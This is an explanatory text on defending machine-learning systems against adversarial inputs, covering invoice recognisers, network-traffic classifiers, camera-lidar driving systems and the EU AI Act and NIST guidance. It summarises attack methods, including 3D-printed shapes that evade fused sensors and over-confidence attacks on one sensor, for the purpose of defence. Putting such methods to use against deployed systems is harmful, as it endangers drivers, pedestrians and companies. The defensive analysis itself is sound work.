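A purchase order is a stronger check on a single invoice. The company recorded the agreed price before the invoice arrived, in a system that the supplier cannot edit. If the order says 1,400 and the recogniser reads 9,400, the software can hold the payment even if the confidence score is 0.999. To defeat this check, the supplier would have to alter the order too or find an accomplice inside the company. Comparing the bank account on the invoice with the one on file works the same way, provided that an emailed request cannot change the account on file.

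Recalculating the total from the individual items is weaker, because the items come from the same page and a forger can alter them to match.

In Li's traffic experiments, models that used only features the simulated attacker could not change withstood the attack but were less accurate on clean traffic. On the RT-IoT2022 benchmark, models that used all the features were more than 99% accurate on clean traffic and 5% to 12% accurate under the 20-try attack. Li then trained models on only five unchangeable features, mostly measurements of the replies. These models were 86% to 92% accurate on clean traffic, and the attack did not affect their accuracy because all 180 rounds left their input identical, character for character.

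That result follows from the design, so its value depends on the list of features being right. One of the five is the duration of the connection, which a real sender could probably extend by sending more slowly. An attacker can also influence features indirectly, since changing the packet count, for instance, changes the packet rate. When Li removed the features under the attacker's direct control but kept those calculated from them, the attack still lowered the hit rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. An invoice system has the same problem if its supposedly independent record of the amount was copied from the recogniser's earlier output.

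Two models that read the same image are only partly independent. Requiring two readings to agree gave Balkanski and colleagues' cheque software some protection, but a single altered image could still fool both models.

Separate sensors can share a weakness too. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues attacked driving systems that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A printed patch changes the camera image but hardly affects an object's shape, so they optimised the shape itself, which affects both sensors. They then 3D-printed objects that the combined system failed to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and ways of combining the sensors.

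A second sensor still makes an attack harder, especially if the attacker can only stick something on a surface or alter a file. The designer has to work out which single action could change both readings, and what the system should do when they differ. If the car brakes whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by blinding one of them. If it instead uses the reading with the higher confidence, an over-confidence attack on one sensor is enough to override the other.

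Outside evidence also helps when the operator is dishonest. Rabanser combines an audit of the model's calibration with verifiable inference, a cryptographic proof that the answers come from the audited model, to counter a lender that makes its model look unsure about certain applicants. This protects applicants from a manipulated model but doesn't address manipulated inputs, because the proof is still valid when the audited model processes them.

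### Limiting what a wrong output can do

A company can also assume that some attacks will pass every check, and set rules that limit the damage. It might cap automatic payments at 2,000, require a second person to approve any new bank account, and limit the total that one supplier can receive in a week. These rules apply whether the confidence score is 0.6 or 0.999, so an attacker can't avoid them by raising the score. The attacker can still split a large theft into small payments, so the company needs the weekly limit as well as the cap on each payment. Splitting the theft also gives reviewers who check payments at random more chances to catch the attacker.

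Delay makes random review more useful. Suppose the company holds every payment for seven days. At ten attacked documents a day, the clerks have a 76% chance of finding at least one before the first payment leaves:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^70 = 0.76

If the discovery leads them to search for similar invoices, they can cancel the whole week's batch. Without the delay, they would make the same discovery after most of the money had gone. Late payment has its own drawbacks, so the company might exempt small payments to suppliers it knows well.

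Limits of this kind require that the system can do less without causing harm. A car, for instance, can drive more slowly in areas where people walk, regardless of its detector's output. A language-model service can similarly restrict the software's permissions. A model that extracts amounts from invoices does not need permission to add a payee, and without that permission it cannot add one by misreading an invoice.

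### The EU AI Act and NIST guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. It treats fail-safe plans and adversarial inputs separately. Providers may make systems robust to errors and faults through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. For cybersecurity, they must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a confidence threshold or any other detection method. A provider that relied only on a low-confidence alarm to meet the cybersecurity requirement would have a weak case, because an attacker can easily avoid triggering it.

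The original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not paying invoices.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The agency's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning names three classes of defence that have held up against altered inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three make the model itself harder to fool, but they reduce accuracy or require more computation. The report does not include detectors of attacked inputs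 among the three, which is consistent with Tramèr's proof that a robust detector is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier.
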